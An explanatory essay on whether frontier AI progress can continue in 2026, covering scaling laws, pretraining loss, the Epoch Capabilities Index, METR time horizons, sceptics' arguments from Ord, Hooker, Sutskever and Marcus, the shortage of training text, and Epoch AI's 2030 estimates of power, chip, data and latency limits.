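# Whether AI progress can continue past technical, financial, environmental and ethical constraints in 2026

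## What drives AI progress and how it is measured

Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time. Nearly all are large language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict text and computer code. Further training turns them into chat assistants or into agents, which carry out a task over many steps with little supervision. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build the best-known frontier models. In 2025 many observers expected their progress to slow. Some thought larger training runs were bringing smaller gains. Others pointed to scarce electricity, spending that revenue might never cover, environmental harm or moral objections. Judging these predictions requires knowing what makes models better and how to compare them.

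### The inputs

Developers make better models using compute, data, algorithms and the work of researchers. Compute is the amount of calculation, counted in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. It comes from specialised chips, and the world's AI computing capacity has grown about a thousandfold since the beginning of 2022, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026). The essay attributes part of that speed to luck, because factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and the same chips suited the training of language models. Vast amounts of text were also already stored on computers. That text is the main data, and developers count it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

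Algorithms are the methods used to lay out the network, adjust it during training and mix the data. Their effect is easiest to see when everything else stays fixed. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, volunteers try to train a small language model as fast as possible, with the same task and standard chips throughout. Since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 documented steps, as described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become*.

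Most of the ideas researchers try in search of those improvements fail. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, interviewed two of the contest's most active contributors and estimated that each one-percent speedup took roughly 16 hours of labour, most of it spent on ideas that failed. Trying an idea also takes compute, so a laboratory that adds researchers without adding chips may gain little. Labour and compute are also becoming harder to separate because AI models now do some of the research. Anthropic calculates that since August 2026 its model Claude has led 26% of the company's AI research and development work and has had some part in over 90% of it (Infobae, *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA*, 2026).

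### Where the compute goes

Most of the argument about returns concerns pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text and code. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, written by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and published in November 2026, calls a pretrained model a compressor. The term is literal, because text that a model predicts well takes fewer bits to store. In Pachocki's simplified picture, a developer builds a large computer, pretrains a model on it, and then applies other techniques to draw out the model's latent abilities.

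Reinforcement learning is now the most important of those techniques. It rewards the model for a good answer or a completed task, and works best where a program can check the result, as in mathematics or coding. Pathways AI's *Glimpses of AI Progress* (2025) describes how models trained this way, such as DeepSeek's R1, learned to check their work and backtrack from bad lines of reasoning, and how they did the same on tasks outside the training, such as writing a story.

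Inference, running a trained model to produce answers, uses the rest of the computing power. Once a model can reason at length, a user can get a better answer by letting it work longer. OpenAI's o1 first showed this on a large scale in late 2024. Developers can therefore raise capability without a larger pretraining run. But this still takes computing power, and every customer's question uses chips that could otherwise train the next model.

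### The scaling law

Pretraining has the most predictable returns. A scaling law is a fitted formula for how a model's prediction error falls as compute, model size and data grow. For compute alone, its simplest form is:

**loss = floor + a × compute^(−b)**

Loss is the model's prediction error on unseen text. It is the average, over all tokens in that text, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The floor is the part of the error that no model could remove, because many sentences can continue in more than one way. The constant *a* sets the amount of removable error at a given amount of compute, and its value depends on the units and the test text. The exponent *b* sets how fast that error shrinks as compute grows.

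In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) measured how loss falls as compute grows, using models with up to 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). They found an exponent of about 0.05 when compute was used efficiently. In their formula, loss keeps falling toward zero, although they noted that the curve must flatten before it gets there.

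Ignoring the floor, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a cut of about 11%. The next tenfold increase removes 11% of what remains, so a hundredfold increase cuts the loss by about 21%. Halving the loss would take 2^20, or roughly a million, times the compute. A floor makes the total loss fall more slowly. If half the present loss were floor, the first tenfold increase would cut the total by only about 5% with the same exponent. Diminishing returns have been part of the law since 2020, so they are not evidence that it has failed. The formula does not predict how much more a model with 11% lower loss can do.

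Developers also have to divide compute between a larger model and more data. For a tenfold increase in compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended a model 5.5 times larger but only 1.8 times as much data. Using results from over 400 trained models, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues found in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. Their 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, outperformed the 280-billion-parameter Gopher on the same compute budget.

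Training takes about six floating-point operations per parameter per token, so Chinchilla's training budget was roughly 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Because Chinchilla was the smaller model, it also needed less compute to run after training.

The disagreement arose partly because Kaplan and colleagues used the same learning-rate schedule, the plan by which a model's adjustments get smaller during training, for runs of every length. This made short runs look worse than they would have with their own schedule. Hoffmann and colleagues also trained larger models and found a slight curve where the earlier work had drawn a straight line. For two years, developers had followed the earlier advice and built models too large for their data. A textbook, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), treats scaling laws as local empirical fits whose slope can differ from one regime to the next. Extending one by several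 powers of ten is therefore risky, though it has worked fairly well so far.

### Pretraining loss as a yardstick

Developers also use loss to track progress. They compute it on text or code held back from training and often call it log-perplexity. A loss of 1, in natural logarithms, corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.7, meaning the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens. OpenAI's published loss figures run from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, to below 0.8 for its recent models. Loss stays useful as models improve because it can keep falling, whereas GPT-4 had more or less exhausted the tests people once gave to GPT-2 and GPT-3.

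Loss is hard to compare across companies because each developer has its own test data and its own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, and both change the result. OpenAI reports its loss on its internal codebase, which outsiders normally can't use. Microsoft published a comparable score for its MAI-2 Base model, but it had OpenAI's permission to use the same test set and happened to use the same tokenizer, according to Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

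No one knows where the floor is, either. As a model approaches it, the curve will flatten even if the model's abilities keep improving. OpenAI expects small improvements near the floor to correspond to larger gains in intelligence. That is plausible, but a flattening curve is hard to interpret because it would also fit a real slowdown.

The largest omission from loss as a measure of progress is everything after pretraining. Jared Kaplan, who co-led the 2020 study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, considers loss an excellent research tool for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) points out that loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage at all. A company could spend a year making its models much more useful without changing their loss.

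### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a score, test the finished model, but they quickly become less useful as scores approach the maximum. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) tracks scores on MMLU, a benchmark whose questions range from history to genetics. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model cannot score much above 93% without cheating. A chart of MMLU alone would wrongly suggest that AI stalled in 2024, because scores were already close to this limit.

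The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is an attempt to get round this by combining many benchmarks into one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives each model a capability number and each benchmark two numbers, a difficulty and a slope, which sets how quickly scores rise once models come within range. The predicted score follows an S-shaped curve in slope × (capability − difficulty). A model far below the difficulty scores no better than chance and one far above it scores close to 100%, so the benchmark separates models well only between those extremes. The method fits all these numbers at once to the known scores, which originally covered about 40 benchmarks and 200 models. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared, because other models' scores link their benchmarks. The paper also uses the scale to measure algorithmic efficiency,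 and estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year.

On the public index from the research organisation Epoch AI, GPT-4 scores about 126, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 and GPT-5 150. Error ranges are wide for older models, with GPT-4's running from 115 to 133.

The ECI reflects gains that don't show up in pretraining loss. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议*, a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post, lists almost the same loss for three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet. Their scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the index, rose from 130 to 133 to 140.

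But the ECI shares the weaknesses of the benchmarks it combines. Developers can tune a model to do well on particular benchmarks without improving it generally, and few benchmarks resemble everyday work. A single score also hides differences between skills, since a model can be excellent at mathematics and poor at planning. Points on the ECI have no meaning outside the scale, so an employer can learn nothing from a ten-point gain alone.

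### The time horizon

METR's measure uses a more natural unit, human working time. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR uses over a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled professionals to do most of them and averages the times of those who succeed. AI agents then attempt the same tasks. For each agent, METR fits a curve for the chance of success against the human time, and the 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

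The horizon depends heavily on the chosen success rate. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The horizon describes the difficulty of the task, not how long an agent can work alone, as people often assume. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people do.

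By early 2026 this test also had too few tasks beyond the newest models' reach to put an upper limit on their abilities. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, was about 12 hours, with a range from 5 to 66. Lee quotes METR's Joel Becker as saying that adding or removing a single task could have changed the result to eight hours or to twenty. Small choices in the analysis also matter more, and METR (2026) found that correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Since May, METR has labelled estimates above 16 hours unreliable on its current tasks. Longer tasks would help, but at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, timing one person on one 160-hour task costs at least $8,000, and few good programmers can take a month off to do it.

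Critics question the human times and tasks behind the graph more than its precision. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the human times come from a very small and biased sample, and that the tasks are contrived. METR concedes much of the criticism of its tasks. They are self-contained and a program can score them, whereas real work involves other people, unclear goals and results that colleagues may dispute.

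Time horizons estimated from benchmarks may be much longer than those models achieve in real work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* estimates 80% time horizons using a rule of thumb that they double with about every five ECI points, then compares them with records of real work at Google and OpenAI. Models reached 80% success on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, the latter after Naam adjusted the figure upward. The benchmark-based estimates were 41 and 33 times longer. Part of the difference is expected, because an expert who knows a codebase needs far less time than the newcomers METR times. Even so, it is safer to use time horizons to track change than to judge what work a model can take over from a person.

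### Three claims about a slowdown

People who predict an AI slowdown may mean that capabilities will stop improving, that they will improve more slowly, or that AI will spread slowly through the economy, and each claim needs different evidence.

If AI capabilities stopped improving, new models would score no higher than old ones on tests where higher scores were still possible, however much their developers spent. A plateau on MMLU cannot show that progress has stopped, because scores are already close to the maximum. A flat pretraining loss cannot show it either, as the results for the three Claude models demonstrate.

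Whether AI progress is slowing has to be judged against an earlier rate of improvement. In Epoch AI's data, the best ECI score grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. A slowdown would be a fall in that growth rate, and it could happen even if the scaling law still holds. If each step requires a multiple of the compute used for the previous one, progress slows once compute stops growing exponentially.

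AI models can improve rapidly even while their use spreads slowly through the economy. When Claude Mythos Preview reached the top of METR's range in May 2026, Faster, Please's *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argued that the record would not by itself persuade companies to give AI control. Slow adoption is not evidence of a technical limit, but it can slow progress because customer revenue funds much of the next round of chips.

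Four kinds of constraint could bring about one or more of these outcomes. Technical constraints are limits on what more compute and data can achieve, and on how fast suppliers can provide chips, electricity and buildings. Financial constraints bind if revenue falls short of what developers and their suppliers have spent, and lenders and investors become unwilling to keep funding them. Environmental constraints come from the power, water and land that data centres use, and from local opposition. People choose ethical constraints, either by refusing to build or use certain systems or by pacing, which means limiting how fast frontier models advance so that safety work can keep up.

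## The view that returns from scaling are running out

Many people who argue that scaling has stopped working cite results that the scaling laws predict. Shukla (2025), in *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, describes a wall where compute grows 10 to 100 times "while accuracy barely moves". Under the 2020 scaling-law exponent, a hundredfold increase in compute is expected to cut the loss by only about a fifth.

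The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, an early believer in scaling, argues in *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’* that returns have always diminished, so anyone announcing a slowdown must mean that results now fall below what the known power laws predict. Few of the serious sceptics of 2025 claimed to have shown this. Some thought the laws still held but further scaling had become too expensive, and others thought lower loss was the wrong goal.

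### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

The claim that scaling had hit a wall spread widely in late 2024, after two news reports that The Obsolete Newsletter discussed. Reuters reported that Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start Safe Superintelligence (SSI), thought the gains from larger pretraining runs had plateaued. Sutskever had done as much as anyone to promote scaling, so people took his view seriously. But SSI had far less money than its rivals, so it stood to benefit if budgets mattered less.

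The other report, from The Information, was about Orion, a model OpenAI was developing. In May 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff to expect a significant improvement on the last flagship model. Employees who tried Orion found that it improved on earlier models, but by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and that it might be no better at coding. Employees and other researchers blamed a shortage of good training text. OpenAI had filled the gap partly with synthetic data, meaning text written by older models, and this made Orion resemble those models.

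OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and many users were disappointed. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI analyst Josh You said that OpenAI probably considered it worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. Each earlier generation of GPT had used roughly a hundred times the compute of the one before. GPT-5, released in August, would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pretraining to continue that trend, but Epoch AI estimates that it used less compute than GPT-4.5.

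GPT-4.5 does not fail Gwern's test. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), its technical improvements were consistent with the scaling laws, but OpenAI discontinued it anyway. The model was about as good as its compute implied, though not good enough to justify what it cost to run.

A shortage of chips explains much of what happened next. OpenAI had around 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025, by You's estimate. It had reportedly trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. The newer H100 is about three times as fast, so a run with a hundred times GPT-4's compute would have needed about 800,000 of them for about three months. Even a run of 10^27 FLOP, roughly half that size, would have tied up around half of OpenAI's chips, which the company needed to serve customers and run experiments.

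OpenAI also had a cheaper way to improve its models. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (Epoch AI, 2025) illustrates this with rough figures. In its example, a developer spends $200 million pretraining a model and $2 million improving it afterwards. With the reinforcement learning methods that appeared in late 2024, the developer could get similar performance by spending only $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on improvements.

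Applying those methods to GPT-4.5 might have produced an even better model, but experiments on a large model are slow and expensive, OpenAI lacked enough suitable training tasks, and Anthropic was ahead in coding. OpenAI chose a smaller model that it could finish sooner. Its spending on compute for research and development still rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5, even though the final training run was smaller.

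This explanation fits the evidence better than a broken scaling law does, but the sceptics still have some support. xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet Grok 4 was not clearly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. At the end of 2025, the claim that much larger runs would bring worthwhile gains was also still a forecast, and You suspected that no one would complete a 10^27 FLOP pretraining run until 2027.

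### What a lower loss costs

The philosopher Toby Ord accepts that the scaling laws hold and thinks they are bad news. Ord's argument in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) starts from the graph of loss against compute in the 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues. Compute on that graph rises a millionfold while the loss only halves, from 6 to 3. Ord then defines accuracy as one divided by the loss, so that halving the loss doubles the accuracy, and turns the formula round:

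**compute needed = constant × accuracy^20**

The corresponding powers are 11 for data and 13 for parameters. Computer scientists usually hope for a power of three or less when they call a problem tractable. The later Chinchilla results are slightly worse, because they show the required resources growing faster than a power law.

Better algorithms help less than they seem to. Ord used an estimate that they cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three each year. This lowers the constant in the formula but leaves the exponent at 20, so each improvement still takes the same multiple of the compute needed for the last one. Ord told 80,000 Hours that developers had already increased compute by a factor of a million. He said they might halve the remaining error once more, but that "probably it's game over" with the halving after that.

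Halving the loss is a very demanding standard, though. GPT-4 used about 70 times the compute of GPT-3. With an exponent of 0.05, that should reduce the loss by only about 19%, yet hardly anyone thought GPT-4 was a marginal improvement. A millionfold increase in compute is a little more than three successive 70-fold increases. The calculation is right, but it is a poor guide to how useful the models become along the way.

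Ord concedes that the value of a model may rise much faster than its accuracy, especially if it becomes able to do work that people are paid for. A huge increase in compute could then be a good investment even if it reduced loss only slightly. But his argument does establish that steady progress from scale alone needs budgets that keep multiplying. *Slowdown After 2028* gives an idea of when they might stop. If the current trend continued, the largest training system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Once spending levels off, only cheaper chips can add compute, and compute growth drops from about 3.55 times a year to 1.4 times. At that rate, it would take another 22 years to match the growth expected between 2022 and 2028.

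### Why reinforcement learning may not rescue scaling

Reinforcement learning produced most of the excitement of 2025 and seemed to offer a way around the cost of pretraining. But Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?*, published that October, argues that it scales even worse than pretraining.

The evidence comes mainly from charts that OpenAI released with its reasoning models. They show scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students. When OpenAI let o1 use 100 times more compute to answer, its score rose from roughly 20% to 80%. When OpenAI instead used 100 times more compute for reinforcement learning, the score rose from about 33% to 66%. That gain is about half as large, so raising the score from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more training compute. A later chart for o3 shows a rise from 26% to 88% with about that large an increase in training compute.

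To compare this with pretraining, Ord uses two earlier estimates that 1,000 times more inference compute improves performance about as much as 100 times more training compute. A hundredfold increase in pretraining compute is roughly the gap between one GPT generation and the next. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many powers of ten as inference for the same gain, so matching that gap would take a million times more reinforcement learning compute.

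The reason may be that a model learns little from each attempt in reinforcement learning. It may work through thousands of steps and receive a single score at the end, whereas in pretraining it gets feedback on every token. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning yields less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining.

Scaling up reinforcement learning was inexpensive at first because developers had started with so little of it. If it adds 1% to the cost of training, ten times as much adds only 10%. This advantage ends when reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, which appears to have happened with Grok 4, based on xAI's own chart. From there, ten times more reinforcement learning makes the whole training run 5.5 times as expensive, and the next tenfold increase raises the total cost nearly tenfold. Ord thought the other leading companies might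 have one more inexpensive tenfold increase left. After that, they would have to rely on longer inference, which costs money every time someone uses the model.

This argument relies heavily on a few charts. OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axis for o1 and published training curves for only one kind of test. In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, Epoch AI objects that the data is thin and adds that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls quickly, so an answer that is too expensive this year may be cheap soon. That weakens the claim that the burden will last, but it doesn't make it any cheaper to be the first to reach the next level of capability.

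Ord's forecast in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, in February 2026, was milder than the essay might suggest. Ord expected "a bit of slowdown this year, though not necessarily much", and appreciable slowing only from 2027. Developers still had room to expand reinforcement learning, and new chips were arriving. METR's time horizons might also keep rising, partly because companies could spend more on inference and the measure takes little account of cost. But Ord thought benchmarks had become less representative, since reinforcement learning mostly improves skills that a program can check and that companies choose to train.

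In another comment in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord also expected companies to return to pretraining to some extent once the easy gains elsewhere had run out. Ord does not rule out a sudden acceleration either. A more recent paper by Ord explores the conditions under which AI that helps with AI research could produce an intelligence explosion, a period of rapidly escalating capabilities.

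### Small models that beat large ones

The computer scientist Sara Hooker questions whether compute is a good guide to which model will be better. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) asked whether bigger is always better, because governments were starting to regulate models by how much compute went into them. Her later essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, argues that the relationship between training compute and performance is highly uncertain and changing fast.

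This view's best-known examples are two small models that outperform much larger ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, beats Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B beats BLOOM 176B with 4.5% as many parameters. Dubach (2026) explains in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* that these are part of a wider pattern, which Hooker found by plotting two years of submissions to a public leaderboard for open models.

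These comparisons are weaker than they look because the small models are newer and their developers had better methods and data. They are good evidence that a company can get more from a given amount of compute than it could a few years ago, but not that a large model built with the new methods would be no better than a small one. To show that, Hooker would need to compare models of different sizes built at the same time and in the same way. Parameter count is also a poor measure of compute, as Chinchilla showed when it outperformed the larger Gopher.

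Hooker's other main point, that scaling laws reliably predict pretraining loss and not much else, is harder to answer. GPT-4.5 is a fairly good example of how a company can forecast the loss of its next model quite precisely and still have little idea which tasks that model will do well, or whether customers will pay for them.

### An age of research

By November 2025 Sutskever had further developed the view that Reuters had reported a year earlier. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he divided recent history into an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025. Scaling had appealed to companies, he said, because it was a low-risk way to spend money. They could buy more chips and collect more data, knowing that they would get something. But budgets were now so large, he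 argued, that another hundredfold increase would make a difference without transforming everything.

Sutskever's main reason is that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning that they are much worse at applying what they have learned to situations that differ from their training. He compares a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique with one who practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and he thinks today's models resemble the first. They can excel at a hard coding test but, in ordinary use, introduce a second bug while fixing the first, then bring back the first while fixing the second.

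Companies must choose tasks for reinforcement learning, and some take ideas from the benchmarks on which they want a new model to do well. This may unintentionally push scores further ahead of general ability.

People also learn mathematics and programming from far less material than models need. Evolution cannot have prepared anyone specifically for programming, so Sutskever infers that humans have a better way of learning, and that researchers could discover it. They might not need enormous computers to do so. The team that developed the transformer, the network design nearly all language models now use, used at most 64 chips from 2017 in any experiment. Sutskever expected current methods to "go some distance and then peter out", and estimated that a system that learns as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away.

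Sutskever's argument is serious and his record is unusually good, but much of the argument is hard to check. He declined to describe the missing principle, and SSI's business depends on there being one. His claim that models generalise poorly is the part outsiders can test.

### Marcus and the hybrid alternative

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, has made a related argument since before ChatGPT, and wrote in 2022 that deep learning was "hitting a wall". Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, argues that scaling laws concern how well a model predicts words, which is different from understanding. He adds that they are observations, like Moore's law for computer chips, and can stop holding. Musk's company xAI gave Grok 3 fifteen times the compute of Grok 2, yet the model still made basic errors and invented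 an earthquake.

Marcus doubted that longer reasoning would solve this, because companies mostly demonstrated it on mathematics and coding, where they can generate large amounts of verified training data, and nothing comparable exists for the real world. Marcus concluded that scale alone would not produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities. Marcus instead favours neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules and conventional programs.

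In 2026 Marcus had to respond to much stronger results. OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written mathematics papers in October. In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) accepted that the system might be a real step towards AGI, but thought it might equally be a clever use of a proof checker and synthetic data in a field where answers can be verified. OpenAI had disclosed too little to tell which. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called the achievement "truly, genuinely amazing", but added that a real AGI would not have needed Alpöge to guide the work for months.

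Marcus now also argues that the industry has quietly adopted the hybrid approach. According to Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026), he said in an interview that companies no longer just enlarge their models, and have surrounded them with ordinary software since late 2023. In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the code of one such system, its programming assistant Claude Code. The code had more than 500,000 lines, and researchers in Abu Dhabi and London estimated that 98.4% of them were infrastructure around a simple loop in which the model outputs a request and the program carries it out.

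Marcus is right that "pure scaling" no longer describes what companies do. But the number of lines of code in a system doesn't show where its ability comes from. In 1980s expert systems, programmers wrote a specialist's knowledge into the rules. As Infobae's columnist notes, the model now supplies that knowledge, while the software around it handles permissions, tools and memory. If any program built around a neural network counts as neurosymbolic, almost no result could be evidence against Marcus's view.

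### Running out of text

Sutskever and the employees who described Orion's problems pointed to a shortage of data. Xataka's *El gran baño de realidad de Yann LeCun* cites an Epoch AI estimate that the internet holds about 300 trillion tokens of good public text, which developers could exhaust between 2026 and 2032. It also cites AI pioneer Yann LeCun's figure that training a typical language model takes about 30 trillion tokens, which a person would need roughly 400,000 years to read at twelve hours a day.

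On those figures, developers could use ten times more text than they do now. Hoffmann and colleagues recommend increasing data and model size in equal proportion, so using ten times the data would take a hundred times the compute. Compute for the largest training runs has been growing about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI, and at that pace developers would run out of new text in about three years. Those who train smaller models on more text, because they are cheaper to run, would run out sooner.

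Forecasts like this have a mixed record. *Zero-Shot Performance Prediction for Probabilistic Scaling Laws* (2025) mentions an earlier prediction that high-quality English text would run out by 2024. Such dates depend heavily on what counts as high quality and how fast models grow. The supply also runs out gradually. Developers run short of the best text first and have to accept worse text or find substitutes.

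One substitute is to train on the same text more than once. Repeated text still helps, but less than new text, and it changes the scaling law. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) compares several formulas by how well they predict training runs that were not used to fit them. On one set of language-model results, a formula that accounts for repetition had an error of 0.069, against 0.109 for the Chinchilla formula, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. Developers can therefore plan for repetition to some extent.

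Developers can in principle generate unlimited synthetic data, but a model trained on older models' writing may inherit their limits, a risk shown by the trouble reported with Orion. Synthetic data works better when something other than the older model can check it, such as a proof checker or a test that runs the code. A developer can also use a large model to write training data for a smaller one, which improves the smaller model but not the most capable models.

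Reinforcement learning goes further and lets a model learn from its own attempts at a task. The scarce resource is then good tasks with reliable scoring rather than text, and companies have whole teams building these tasks. Reinforcement learning addresses the data shortage in mathematics and programming, but it helps much less with work that no program can score. Ord's figures also suggest that it is an expensive way to learn.

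LeCun instead concludes from the shortage that scaling language models will never reach human-level intelligence and that AI has to learn from the physical world. His reason is that a four-year-old has taken in more raw data through sight and touch than the largest model has ever received.

### What the sceptics expected of 2026

Some of these arguments are easier to test than others. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, distinguish the claim that error falls as a power law of compute, which measurements can refute, from the claim that new abilities will emerge as error falls. They consider the second claim unfalsifiable because it doesn't specify which abilities will appear or when. Sceptics' predictions that something important will remain missing have the same problem.

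Ord and Marcus made explicit forecasts for 2026. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus expected no AGI in 2026 or 2027, more work on neurosymbolic AI, and household robots that were little more than demonstrations. Marcus also thought people would look back on 2025 as the peak of a financial bubble. The other expectations in the table follow from the arguments, but their proponents did not state them as forecasts for 2026.

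| Argument | What to expect in 2026 | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The scaling law is failing | Larger pretraining runs have a higher loss than earlier results predict | Loss stays on the predicted curve |
| Ord: more scale costs too much | A slight slowdown, then a clearer one from 2027 | Progress speeds up without a matching rise in compute |
| Hooker: compute is a poor guide to performance | New small models keep beating older large ones, and the largest training runs often fail to produce the best model | With similar methods, larger models are consistently better |
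| Sutskever: models generalise badly | Test scores rise much faster than ability on unfamiliar work | Training on some tasks brings large gains on very different ones |
| Marcus: scale does not bring reliability | No AGI, and continued basic errors outside checkable fields | Models become dependable at open-ended work |
| Text is running out | Pretraining brings smaller gains as developers reuse text | Larger runs keep paying off with repeated or synthetic data |

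## The view that growth can continue to 2030

The best-known argument that growth can continue is Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, published in August 2024. It starts with whether larger training runs are physically possible, whereas sceptics mostly question whether they are worth the money. Training compute had recently grown about fourfold a year, and Epoch AI looked for anything that would stop that growth before the end of the decade.

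That growth was faster than some of the quickest technological expansions on record. Mobile phone adoption grew about twofold a year at its peak in the 1980s, and human genome sequencing grew 3.3-fold a year at its peak. The largest training runs of 2024 used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Six more years at the same rate would multiply that by 4^6, or roughly 4,000, giving 2 × 10^29 FLOP in 2030. That would be as large a jump in compute from GPT-4 as GPT-4 was from GPT-2. GPT-2 produced rudimentary text in 2019 and GPT-4 solved difficult problems in 2023, so another jump of that size might bring a similar improvement in capabilities.

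### Four limits on the largest run

Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that electricity, chips, data and communication delays would each allow in 2030. It assumed that a run would last two to nine months and that one developer could use 10% to 40% of the available AI power or chips for it.

The electricity estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP on 16,000 H100 chips. Each chip needed about 1,700 watts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment, so the whole system drew 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be 5,000 times larger. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient by 2030, lower-precision arithmetic to double the efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together, these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 200 times Llama's, or 6 gigawatts. All the data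 centres in the United States averaged about 20 gigawatts at the time.

Epoch AI expected US data-centre capacity to grow from about 40 gigawatts to 90 by 2030. Ordinary internet and cloud services would need 60, leaving 30 for AI. If one developer had a third of the AI capacity and put 80% of its share into one training run, that run would have 8 gigawatts. No single campus was likely to offer more than 5 gigawatts, so the developer would probably have to split the training among several sites.

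A developer could also pay for new power stations. Gas and solar plants can take under two years to build, and by 2030 the power infrastructure would add only about 40% to the cost of the chips. But new transmission lines take about ten years, and the average wait to connect a power station to the US grid had reached five years. Epoch AI left any such extra construction out of its estimate, which makes the estimate conservative.

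The supply of chips was limited by advanced packaging, which joins a processor to its memory, and by production of the memory itself. Epoch AI expected output to grow by 30% to 100% a year, based on manufacturers' plans. Its median projection left enough chips for a training run of 9 × 10^29 FLOP, after subtracting those that would go to rival developers and those needed to answer customers' queries.

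The data estimate is less certain. The largest known training sets held about 15 trillion tokens, and the indexed web held about 500 trillion after removing duplicates. Using all of it would provide about 30 times more data, enough under the Chinchilla rule for 900 times the compute, or 8 × 10^28 FLOP. This is less than half the target, so images and video would have to make up the difference. Epoch AI counted an image or a second of video as roughly 22 tokens, which adds about 400 trillion tokens, but it acknowledged that models may not learn much about reasoning from them. It left out synthetic data, which could extend the supply but might double the compute needed.

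Communication delays matter because a model learns in steps. In each step, the chips process one batch of text, pool their results and adjust the model. The next batch needs the adjusted model, so the chips cannot start it until the step is finished. Within a step, the text has to pass through the network's layers in order, forward and then back, and the chips exchange results at every layer. Each exchange takes millionths of a second, and adding chips does not remove the wait. A larger model has more layers and needs more text, so at some size the waits alone fill all the months available for training. Larger batches reduce the number of steps, but beyond a certain size the extra text brings little benefit.

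Epoch AI found that these delays would not prevent a training run unless it was at least 15 times larger than the 2030 target. The distance between sites hardly changes this. Even if data centres were connected by an 11,000-kilometre loop of fibre, synchronising them would take 110 milliseconds, which would allow about 240 million training steps in 300 days.
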